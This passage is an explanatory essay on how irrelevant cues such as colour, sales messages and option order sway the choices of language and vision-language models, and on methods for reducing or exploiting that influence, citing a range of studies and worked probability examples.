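The fairest comparison is between pairs with equal ratings and pairs with equal ratings and prices, because the products were the same. For 14 of the 17 models, the messages had a larger effect when prices were also equal. This is the best evidence for the argument, though it can't show whether the messages became more persuasive or there was less to outweigh them. The effects were also large compared with those on people, who were 9.9 points more likely to choose a product with a message when they compared the ordinary pairs.

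The results don't transfer directly to colour. A best-seller claim is some evidence that a product is good, so it is a sensible tie-breaker, and a two-for-one offer is an even better reason to choose a product. A blue background gives a shopper no such reason. Many models also became more sensitive to the order of the products once the ratings and prices matched. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it viewed first, and the messages didn't affect its choices.

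A clear instruction can also weaken or strengthen a cue's effect by telling the model how to treat the cue, without having to outweigh it. In a further test of six models, the message's effect nearly vanished when the prompt said that the user didn't trust experts' recommendations. When the prompt said that the user valued them highly, the models almost always followed the message.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) tested a sentence that is closer to an irrelevant colour. Each trial described two very similar products in text, and one description also said that every unit had a printed serial number. GPT-4o chose that product 99% of the time when the prices were equal, but only half the time when it cost about 2% more. As the argument predicts, the trivial detail settled a tie, but a small difference in price was enough to offset it.

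However, only GPT-4o did this. At equal prices, five other models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet, chose the product with the serial number between 42% and 53% of the time. Irrelevant details had little influence on most of them even when the options were otherwise tied, as was also true of LLaMA in Ong's game.

Another result from the same study goes against the argument. One product's description said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which express the same fact. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the first product 72% of the time, or 22 points above an even split. It still chose that product more than half the time until the product cost about 22% more than the other. Without this wording, GPT-4o chose the more expensive of two identical products only 1% of the time at a 10% premium. The wording therefore changed roughly half of its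 choices at that premium, far more than at equal prices.

This happened because the wording made GPT-4o less sensitive to price. In Buecheler and colleagues' estimates, each extra percentage point on the price lowered the log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1 when there were no cues, but by only 0.1 with this wording. The simple formula doesn't allow for this, because it only adds the pull to the task's reasons. A colour might only break ties, like the serial number, or it might change how much weight a model gives to everything else on the page.

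### Is a lean between equal options harmless?

A preference for blue does no harm when both buttons ring the same bell, but an instruction can also leave a choice open when the consequences matter. Someone who asks for "a hotel near the station" may care about noise and not mention it. As Cherep and colleagues point out, people delegate tasks partly to avoid spelling out every detail. In the formula, Δ*u* includes only the reasons the model has, so it can be zero even when one hotel is much better for the user.

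Suppose a user asks for the quieter of two hotels, and the model always picks the one with the blue picture. If colour has nothing to do with noise, the model will be right half the time, the same as a coin toss. The preference does harm if hotels with blue pictures tend to be noisier, or if it leads the model to decide when it could have looked for more information. In the second case, deciding by coin toss would have harmed the user too.

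The options can also be people. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined models that had to choose between candidates, such as a man and a woman, and sometimes claimed to choose at random. When the researchers swapped the candidates' order, most models still favoured the same one more often than chance would predict. Models kept strong preferences even when told to answer randomly. An employer may consider two candidates equally good, but a candidate whom the model repeatedly passes over has reason to object. The study compared social groups, not colours, but a model that favoured people photographed in blue clothes would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

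### One lean across many users

A colour association may still seem too weak to matter beside other influences, especially position bias, which also grows when the options are similarly good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models acting as judges show this bias most when the answers are close in quality. In Buecheler and colleagues' text experiment, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. When the researchers instead showed models a screenshot of both products, position influenced the choices so strongly that they couldn't measure the effect of an image cue.

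The formula shows how this could hide a colour effect. Suppose *b* is 0.5 towards blue and position adds a pull of 4 towards the left. The model then chooses blue 98.9% of the time when it is on the left and 2.9% when it is on the right. If each arrangement is equally common, the model chooses blue 50.9% of the time overall. Without the position bias, it would choose blue 62.2% of the time.

That small difference can still add up. If half the users see blue on the left, the position bias favours each colour equally often, but the pull towards blue remains. Over a million choices, blue would get about 509,000 and red 491,000, whereas chance alone would typically move each total by only about 500. A company that sells the red product might notice the difference, though no individual user would.

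Human advisers also have biases, but these differ from person to person and partly cancel out. A single model has much the same bias in every conversation, although the wording and language of the request can change it. If models from different companies share the bias, switching between them won't help.

Some evidence suggests that different models give similar answers to open requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests with many acceptable answers and asked models to answer 100 of them 50 times each. They converted the answers to vectors to measure their similarity. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

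Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these figures exaggerate the problem. Two answers to one request share a topic and often a format, so their vectors will be similar even if their ideas are not. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still had similarities above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear how much more uniform models' answers are than people's.

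When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and many people might also say "river". The result shows that separate models can make the same choice when a request leaves it open, but it doesn't show that they share a colour preference.

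The evidence that models agree on colour is mixed. Ong's models all leaned the same way, though sometimes only slightly, but the models in Zheng and colleagues' tests of random choice often favoured different colours. Users of different models may therefore get results biased in different directions, which would limit the total effect.

Sellers can also exploit a model's consistent preference. Buecheler and colleagues tried nine sales sentences on each of five pairs of headphones, picked the one that worked best on GPT-4o, and tested it again. With the chosen sentence, the seller could charge a premium 13.3 percentage points higher than the average for all nine before GPT-4o became as likely to choose the rival product. A seller could test background colours in much the same way, and changing one costs almost nothing.

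How much a seller would gain depends on how strong the model's preference is. For $130 headphones, GPT-4o's preference for the serial number was worth about $2.60, compared with about $17 for a strong best-seller claim. If a colour preference is as weak as assumed, a rival could cancel it with a small discount or by using the same colour, so it would be a minor problem in a shop with visible prices. It could matter more when there is no price to offset it, as in a choice between two free news stories.

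### When training leaves the choice open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce several models that do equally well on tests but behave differently in use. This is different from an open instruction, because training and tests can leave a model's behavior undetermined even when the user's request is completely clear.

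The two kinds of underspecification can combine. Suppose one VLM has a pull of 0.5 towards blue and another has an equal pull towards red. Both take a test in which the task favours the correct answer by 4, and the correct answer is blue on half of the questions and red on the rest. At a temperature of 1, each VLM scores 98.0%, because its pull helps on half of the questions and hurts on the other half. When told to "choose one", the first picks the blue button 62% of the time and the second 38%. A developer could replace the first VLM with the second, see no change in the test score, and reverse the pull for every user who leaves the choice open.

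## When is following a colour convention right, and what reduces unwanted influence?

A developer could stop a VLM from favouring either button by making it ignore colour, but it might then fail to find an emergency stop. Colour is sometimes the best evidence available, so it helps to know when a model should use it before trying to reduce its influence.

### Colour codes that people rely on

Traffic lights use red for stop and green for go, and emergency stop buttons are usually red on a yellow background. ISO 3864, an international standard for safety signs in workplaces and public buildings, also gives colours fixed meanings:

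| Colour | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red ring with a diagonal bar | Prohibition | No smoking |
| Red square | Fire equipment | Fire extinguisher |
| Yellow | Warning of a hazard | High voltage |
| Blue | Mandatory action | Wear ear protection |
| Green | Safe condition | Emergency exit |

People who ask a VLM what a safety sign means want it to apply the sign's colour code, and general associations from the web are only a rough guide to that code. In ISO 3864, yellow marks hazard warnings, while red can also mark equipment that people need to find in a fire. A blue sign tells people what they must do and has nothing to do with calm. A separate international guideline for public alerts does use red for danger, so the meaning of red depends on which code applies.

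Knowing what red means is also different from avoiding it. A robot should press the red button when a worker shouts "stop the machine", but not when the worker asks it to start the conveyor belt. A general tendency to avoid red would help the robot start the belt, but could lead to an injury if it kept the robot from pressing the button in an emergency.

These codes rarely depend on colour alone. The red lamp in a traffic light is usually at the top, and a prohibition sign has a diagonal bar as well as red covering at least 35% of its area. A VLM can therefore check the colour against the position or shape, which is useful when coloured lighting or a poor photograph makes the colour hard to judge.

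### When red means that the price rose

On US stock displays, green usually means a share price has risen and red means it has fallen. Mainland China uses the opposite colours (BBC, *Red v Green*), so a screen full of green is bad news for investors there (Daily Lobo, a student newspaper, 2017). BloombergQuint's *The Oddest Things About China's $7.4 Trillion Stock Market* (2018) attributes China's choice of colours to red's reputation as a lucky colour in Chinese culture and green's negative connotations, and notes that the Tokyo Stock Exchange also uses red for rises.

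Suppose a user shows a VLM a Shanghai candlestick chart with one bar per day and asks whether the price rose on Tuesday. The ends of each bar's thick part mark the opening and closing prices, but on many charts only the colour shows which is which. If Tuesday's bar is red and the model relies on red's link with danger or loss, it will wrongly answer that the price fell, because red conventionally marks a rise on Chinese charts.

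The colour is only as informative as the model's knowledge of the convention. Let *q* be the probability that a display uses the mainland Chinese colours, and suppose that rises and falls are equally common. Then the probability that a red bar means a rise is:

$$P(\text{rose}\mid\text{red})=\frac{\tfrac12\,q}{\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(1-q)}=q$$

The price almost certainly rose if the chart comes from a Shanghai broker and *q* is 0.95, and almost certainly fell if it comes from a New York broker and *q* is 0.05. With no clue about the source, *q* might be 0.5, and the model then can't tell from the colour whether the price rose or fell. A minus sign beside the price would show that it fell, whatever the colour.

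A model should still tell an American who asks about the Shanghai chart that the price rose, ideally noting that red marks a rise there. If the same person wants a chart for colleagues in New York, green is the better colour for rises. Emotional associations can't replace knowledge of these conventions, because a model can't infer how a particular trading app uses colour from a link between red and joy in China.

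### A test for using colour

These cases suggest a test: does the colour carry information, in this setting and for this user, about what the user asked? In terms of probability, the colour passes if it would change how likely each answer is to be right, after the model has taken account of everything else it knows. The test gives these results for some of the examples so far:

| Request | What the colour tells the model | Should it affect the result? |
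|---|---|---|
| "Stop the machine", beside a red button on a yellow plate | Which control is probably the emergency stop | Yes |
| "Did the price rise?", with a red bar from Shanghai | That it rose | Yes |
| "Did the price rise?", with a red bar from an unknown market | Almost nothing | Not until the model knows the convention |
| "Press one", with two buttons for the same bell | Nothing | No |
| "Which hotel is quieter?", with one picture mostly blue | Nothing about noise | No |
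| "Draw a poster that warns of danger" | How viewers will probably read it | Yes, if the viewers share the association |

Colour can be useful even when no official code applies, as with the poster, because the user wants to communicate with people who have their own colour associations.

The red and green shading in Ong's prisoner's dilemma is a harder case, because the models couldn't tell whether anyone meant it as advice. Colour is also weak evidence when the person who chose it wants to influence the decision. A seller can make a background green without improving the product, so a model has to consider who chose the colour as well as what it usually means.

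The countermeasures below are most useful when a colour fails this test. When it passes, reducing its influence can make the model's decisions worse.

### Telling a model to ignore the picture or think first

The simplest countermeasure is an instruction. Ong tested this with the pictures of kind and aggressive people, which had no bearing on the game. In one version, the question began with "Ignoring the image". In another, the prompt told the three open models to think step by step before answering. These are the average numbers of extra defections, out of 200 rounds, after an aggressive picture compared with a kind one:

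| Model | No countermeasure | "Ignoring the image" | *p* for the change | Step-by-step reasoning | *p* for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.008 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.3 | 6.1 | 0.07 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3 | 2.5 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5 | 14.3 | 0.26 | 4.4 | 0.003 |
| Pixtral-12B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.002 |
| LLaMA 3.2 (11B) | 0.6 | −2.3 | 0.17 | −5.4 | 0.016 |

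"Ignoring the image" clearly helped only GPT-4o, where the effect was already small, at about 1% of rounds. The average effect fell further in Gemini, but results varied so much between pictures that the change could easily be due to chance. Reasoning removed most of the effect in Qwen and Pixtral. LLaMA had hardly reacted to the pictures before, and with reasoning it defected slightly less after aggressive ones. Ong suggests that reasoning may have amplified the picture's influence, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

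Reasoning also changed Qwen's decisions. The number of rounds in which it defected, out of 200, rose from roughly 60 to 77, depending on the kind of picture, to between 115 and 119. The prompt asked it to think step by step, plan ahead and consider the other player's mind, so it may have adopted a new strategy. A developer who adds reasoning to reduce a bias therefore needs to check whether the new decisions are better, not just whether they vary less.

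Both tests used pictures of behaviour, so they don't show how well either method reduces the influence of colour. If a payoff table is shaded, an instruction to ignore the image would tell the model to disregard the numbers as well as the shading. It could also make a model miss a red warning light. An instruction to ignore only the shading would discard less, but Ong didn't test one. Reasoning leaves the whole image available but makes answers slower and more expensive.

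### Hiding parts of the picture

Ong tested a way to reduce colour's influence on Pixtral. A vision-language model like Pixtral divides a picture into small patches and turns each into a vector, called an image token. Ong hid between 50% and 90% of these tokens, hoping to remove those that carried irrelevant colour. One method hid the tokens that received the least attention from the model, and the other hid those least related to the words of the instruction. The prompt had no written explanation of the payoffs, so Pixtral needed the picture.

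The colour effect shrank steadily once Ong hid more than 70% of the tokens, but it remained statistically significant until 90%. To check whether Pixtral could still read the table, Ong asked it eight questions about the payoffs for each colouring. At 80%, its written reasoning showed that it could no longer make out the table, and its correct answers seemed to be guesses. The colours therefore still affected Pixtral's choice after the numbers had become unreadable, whereas a countermeasure should remove the colours' influence and keep the numbers readable.

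Converting the picture to greyscale would remove hue more directly while keeping the numbers. It would also remove the colour difference between a red emergency stop and a blue start button of similar brightness. Some effects of colour would remain, since pure green would still look lighter than pure red.

### Describing first and deciding later

Another approach lets the model look at the picture but not while it decides. Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, tested this on questions that compare two things in a photograph, such as whether a frisbee and a dress have different colours. Their method works as follows:

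1. Ask the model to describe the relevant property of each object in a separate conversation, with the picture but without the original question.
2. Compare the two descriptions without the picture, either with a fixed rule or by giving them to the model with the question.
3. Average the resulting probabilities with those from the model's direct answer. If a description is missing, keep the direct answer.

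The new method Wu and Latecki tested raised mean accuracy on 957 questions from 72.4% to 83.2% across eight open VLMs with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had often seen the objects correctly but answered wrongly. In 66.3% of the wrong direct answers to questions about colour and material, the models' own descriptions led to the right answer. Some models tended to answer "same" and others "different", whatever the picture showed. When Wu and Latecki asked about the same pair in two wordings, the direct answers contradicted each other 31.4% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the new method.

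On questions for which seven of the models gave both descriptions, returning those descriptions raised accuracy by 15.0 percentage points when the picture was removed and by 6.8 when it stayed in view. Writing the descriptions and an answer in a single reply barely helped, and step-by-step reasoning added only 2.8 points on the full set. The description method took 2.8 times as long as a direct answer, while step-by-step reasoning took 21.7 times as long.

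These results bear on colour symbolism only indirectly, because the questions had correct answers and the bias was towards the word "same" or "different" rather than towards a red or blue object. If a model describes two buttons as "red" and "blue", those words may also bring the association into the decision, because the language model learned it partly from text. But deciding from descriptions could reduce the effect of salience, because a bright red button stands out less in a sentence than in an image.

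To keep colour symbolism out, the descriptions would have to omit colour and mention only things like each button's label and function. But colour is the most useful feature of an unlabelled emergency stop. Even a detailed description can omit something important. When Wu and Latecki used general captions of up to 512 tokens, the captions mentioned both objects in the question only 34% to 51% of the time, and accuracy was lower than with direct answers.

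### Saying what matters

A user can reduce colour's influence by giving the model a more specific criterion. "Choose the hotel with the quieter rooms" favours one hotel if the reviews mention noise, whereas a blue picture can have more influence when the instruction is "choose a nice hotel".

*AmbiBench* (2026), which tested agents that operate phones, shows how much agents can depend on such details. One agent, AutoGLM, completed 65.2% of tasks when the instructions were detailed, but none when they were ambiguous and it couldn't ask questions. This drop overstates how much its skill declined, because an agent can't reliably satisfy requirements that nobody has told it. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) similarly found that agents building websites coped better with noisy instructions than with missing information. A user may therefore do better to include a few unnecessary details than to leave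 out an important one.

Giving an agent criteria for a choice can also make it ignore useful information. An agent told to judge two heaters only by price and rating might disregard a red safety notice on one of them. If the user knows what a colour means, saying so is safer than forbidding the agent to consider it. For example, telling the agent "The button colours are decorative" removes the false clue without telling it to ignore any warning text. Stating criteria also doesn't help if the options tie on all of them, because colour can still decide the choice.

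### Getting a model to ask

If the model doesn't know what the user wants, it can ask. The user's answer can settle a choice that the picture leaves open. In recent tests, however, models rarely asked without special prompting or training.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, attribute VLMs' failure to ask for clarification to training that rewards answering over asking. They created ClearVQA, a set of ambiguous questions about pictures, and found that training on such examples taught VLMs to ask reasonable questions and use the replies. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) also reports that a VLM with an ordinary prompt usually gave a wrong answer when it should have asked for more information.

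A model may recognise that an instruction is ambiguous and still not ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when simply asked the question, they typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. The study used only text, but it suggests that a separate check for ambiguity may work better than relying on the model to raise the problem.

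Asking for clarification isn't always the best response either. In *AQuA*, Jang and Kim (2026) distinguish four cases. If the question is clear, the model should answer it directly. If the question is vague but one object stands out, the model should still answer directly, because the user probably means that object. If two or three objects are plausible, it can describe them all. If many are, as when someone asks "What shape is this furniture?" about a crowded room, it should ask which one the user means.

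Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, chose the right response for only 0.8% of the crowded pictures. Larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also tended to pick an object and answer confidently. People didn't fully agree on the best response, though. A majority vote matched Jang and Kim's preferred response in 32 of 50 examples, both for the crowded pictures and for those with two or three plausible objects.

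Jang and Kim measure an object's salience, or how much it stands out, by its size and its distance from the centre of the picture. Under their rules, salience can be useful evidence of what "this" refers to. It is much weaker evidence of which button to press, because the user hasn't referred to a particular button and the more noticeable one may be an emergency stop.

It is fairly easy to make models ask more often, but harder to make them ask at the right time. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, tried to do both with three open VLMs of about 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which changes the model's internal vectors while it writes an answer:

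$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original vector at one layer of the model, and *v* is the average difference between the vectors for answers that deal with the ambiguity and those for answers that assume one meaning. The number *α* sets the strength of the change, and a negative value discourages asking.

Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous ClearVQA questions with steering alone, 44% with a prompt telling it to ask when the question was unclear, and 92% with both. However, using both also led the models to ask or list alternatives when the question was clear. Riedler and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether each question was ambiguous, and used its prediction to encourage or discourage asking. The models then responded appropriately to 77.0% of all questions on average, up from 59.0% with only prompting and steering.

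*CLEAT* (2026) found a similar distinction in agents that followed text instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask 83.95% of the time. Other methods asked at similar rates but differed substantially in how accurately they judged the need to ask.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking takes the user's time, and the reply may be wrong. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when asking is worthwhile. In their simulation, a robot that has failed at a task can choose a repair based on its own diagnosis, which is correct with probability *p*, or ask a person first. The right repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong repair adds 10 more, and a question adds 3. The person identifies the problem correctly 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names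 the wrong problem 5% of the time.

The expected costs are:

$$C_{\text{act}}=p+11(1-p)=11-10p$$

$$C_{\text{ask}}=3+0.8+0.15(11-10p)+0.05\times 11=6-1.5p$$

The robot should ask if *p* is below about 0.59. That threshold would rise to 0.82 if each question carried a penalty of 1 unit. If the penalty were 10, the robot should never ask.

The same calculation shows why colour conventions can be useful. Suppose a robot has to stop a conveyor belt with one of two unmarked buttons, and the costs are the same. If it has no information about which one to press, *p* is 0.5, so acting costs 6 on average and asking costs 5.25. If one button is red and the robot assigns a 90% probability to it being the stop button, acting costs 2 on average and asking costs 4.65. Ignoring the colour would lead the robot to ask an unnecessary question while the belt kept running. If both buttons rang the same bell,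 neither choice would be wrong, so asking would only add to the cost.

Pathak and Krishna tested six open VLMs with 7 to 16 billion parameters and found that they didn't make this trade-off. The models asked about as often even when the penalty for a question quadrupled, and their stated confidence didn't predict whether their diagnoses were right. Asking did help, though. The four models with enough data were right 70% to 81% of the time after asking, close to the simulated person's own accuracy of 80%.

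A model's apparent caution can depend on the order of the answer options. Pathak and Krishna moved "cannot be determined" from last to first. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that they tested this way, the rate at which the model chose that option fell from 78–100% to 0–6%. A VLM that declines to choose between red and blue buttons may therefore just be following the order of the options.

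*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) queries a language model several times about an instruction to estimate the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. A separate program, rather than the model, then chooses to execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, depending on which has the lowest expected cost.

Derner penalises carrying out an unsafe instruction 20 times as heavily as asking an unnecessary question. Under these penalties, if an instruction can only be "clear" or "unsafe", the robot should act only when it is more than 18/19 (about 95%) sure that the instruction is clear. If the instruction can only be "clear" or "ambiguous", the robot needs to be more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure.

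On household instructions, the average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods, which included stating the penalties in the prompt. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but it needed eleven model responses for each decision instead of one. Derner tested three small models on written descriptions of scenes, so the results don't show how well the method handles colours in a picture.

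The wording of a question also affects how many questions a robot has to ask. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) point out in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* that people may give wrong or uncertain answers to questions they find difficult, which leads to more questions. Their robot uses a VLM to find visible differences between objects and asks about one that people can easily recognise. Colour can help here just by telling objects apart, without any symbolic meaning, as in "Do you want the red cup or the blue one?"

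*CLARA* (2026) found that VLMs tended to overestimate how well they understood vague requests to robots, and that asking clarifying questions made the results more consistent and closer to what users wanted. But a robot that asks about everything makes delegating a task much less convenient. It also fails to use conventions that the user may reasonably expect it to know, and in an emergency the delay could be dangerous.

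### Repeating the decision with the colours exchanged

If colour shouldn't matter, a program can show the model both versions of a choice, as in a colour-swap test, and combine the results. In the simple formula, an association adds *b* to the task's reasons for option A (Δ*u*) in one version and subtracts it in the other. Averaging the log-odds cancels it:

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\Delta u+b}{T}+\frac{\Delta u-b}{T}\right)=\frac{\Delta u}{T}$$

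Averaging the probabilities instead doesn't fully remove the effect. Suppose the temperature is 1, the task favours A by 2 and the association has a strength of 4. The model chooses A 99.8% of the time with one colouring and 11.9% with the other, for an average of 55.8%. Averaging the log-odds gives 88.1%, the same as with no association. If a company doesn't provide the model's probabilities, a program can accept an option only when the model chooses it in both versions, and otherwise ask the user or choose at random.

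Ong used the swap to measure the effect of colour, not to correct it, so it is unclear how well the swap would work as a correction. Wu and Latecki tried a similar method, giving six VLMs the answer options in both orders and averaging the results, but accuracy rose only from 74.0% to 74.4%. Exchanging the order can remove a preference for the first option, but not a preference for the word "different". Removing colour and position effects together would take four versions of the choice, and the recoloured pictures would have to be as easy to read as the originals.

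The method also removes any useful information in the colours. If the program swaps the colours of a red emergency stop and a blue start button, the model may correctly follow the convention in each version and choose a different button each time. The program would then treat a clear choice as undecided, so it should swap the colours only if there is good reason to think they are irrelevant. The method also needs an image that can be edited. A robot can't easily repaint the buttons, so it would have to edit its camera image.

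### Letting code make a random choice

When options really are equivalent, the simplest solution is a random-number generator. All seven models that Zheng and colleagues tested were far from random when asked to choose at random, but ordinary code can give each option the same probability. The model lists the options that satisfy the instruction, and the code chooses one. With two bells, each button has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever its colour, label or position.

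The model's preferences can still affect which options reach the list. If the model leaves out the red button because it looks dangerous, the code will choose blue every time. A developer can check for this by recording the lists and rerunning some of the tasks with the colours swapped. On a web page, the code may be able to find all the matching buttons without using the model.

Random selection ignores every difference between the options, including any the user would have cared about. It also makes the result less predictable, which could annoy someone who expects the same button each time. If the list mistakenly treats an emergency stop and a start button as equivalent, the code will press the wrong one half the time.
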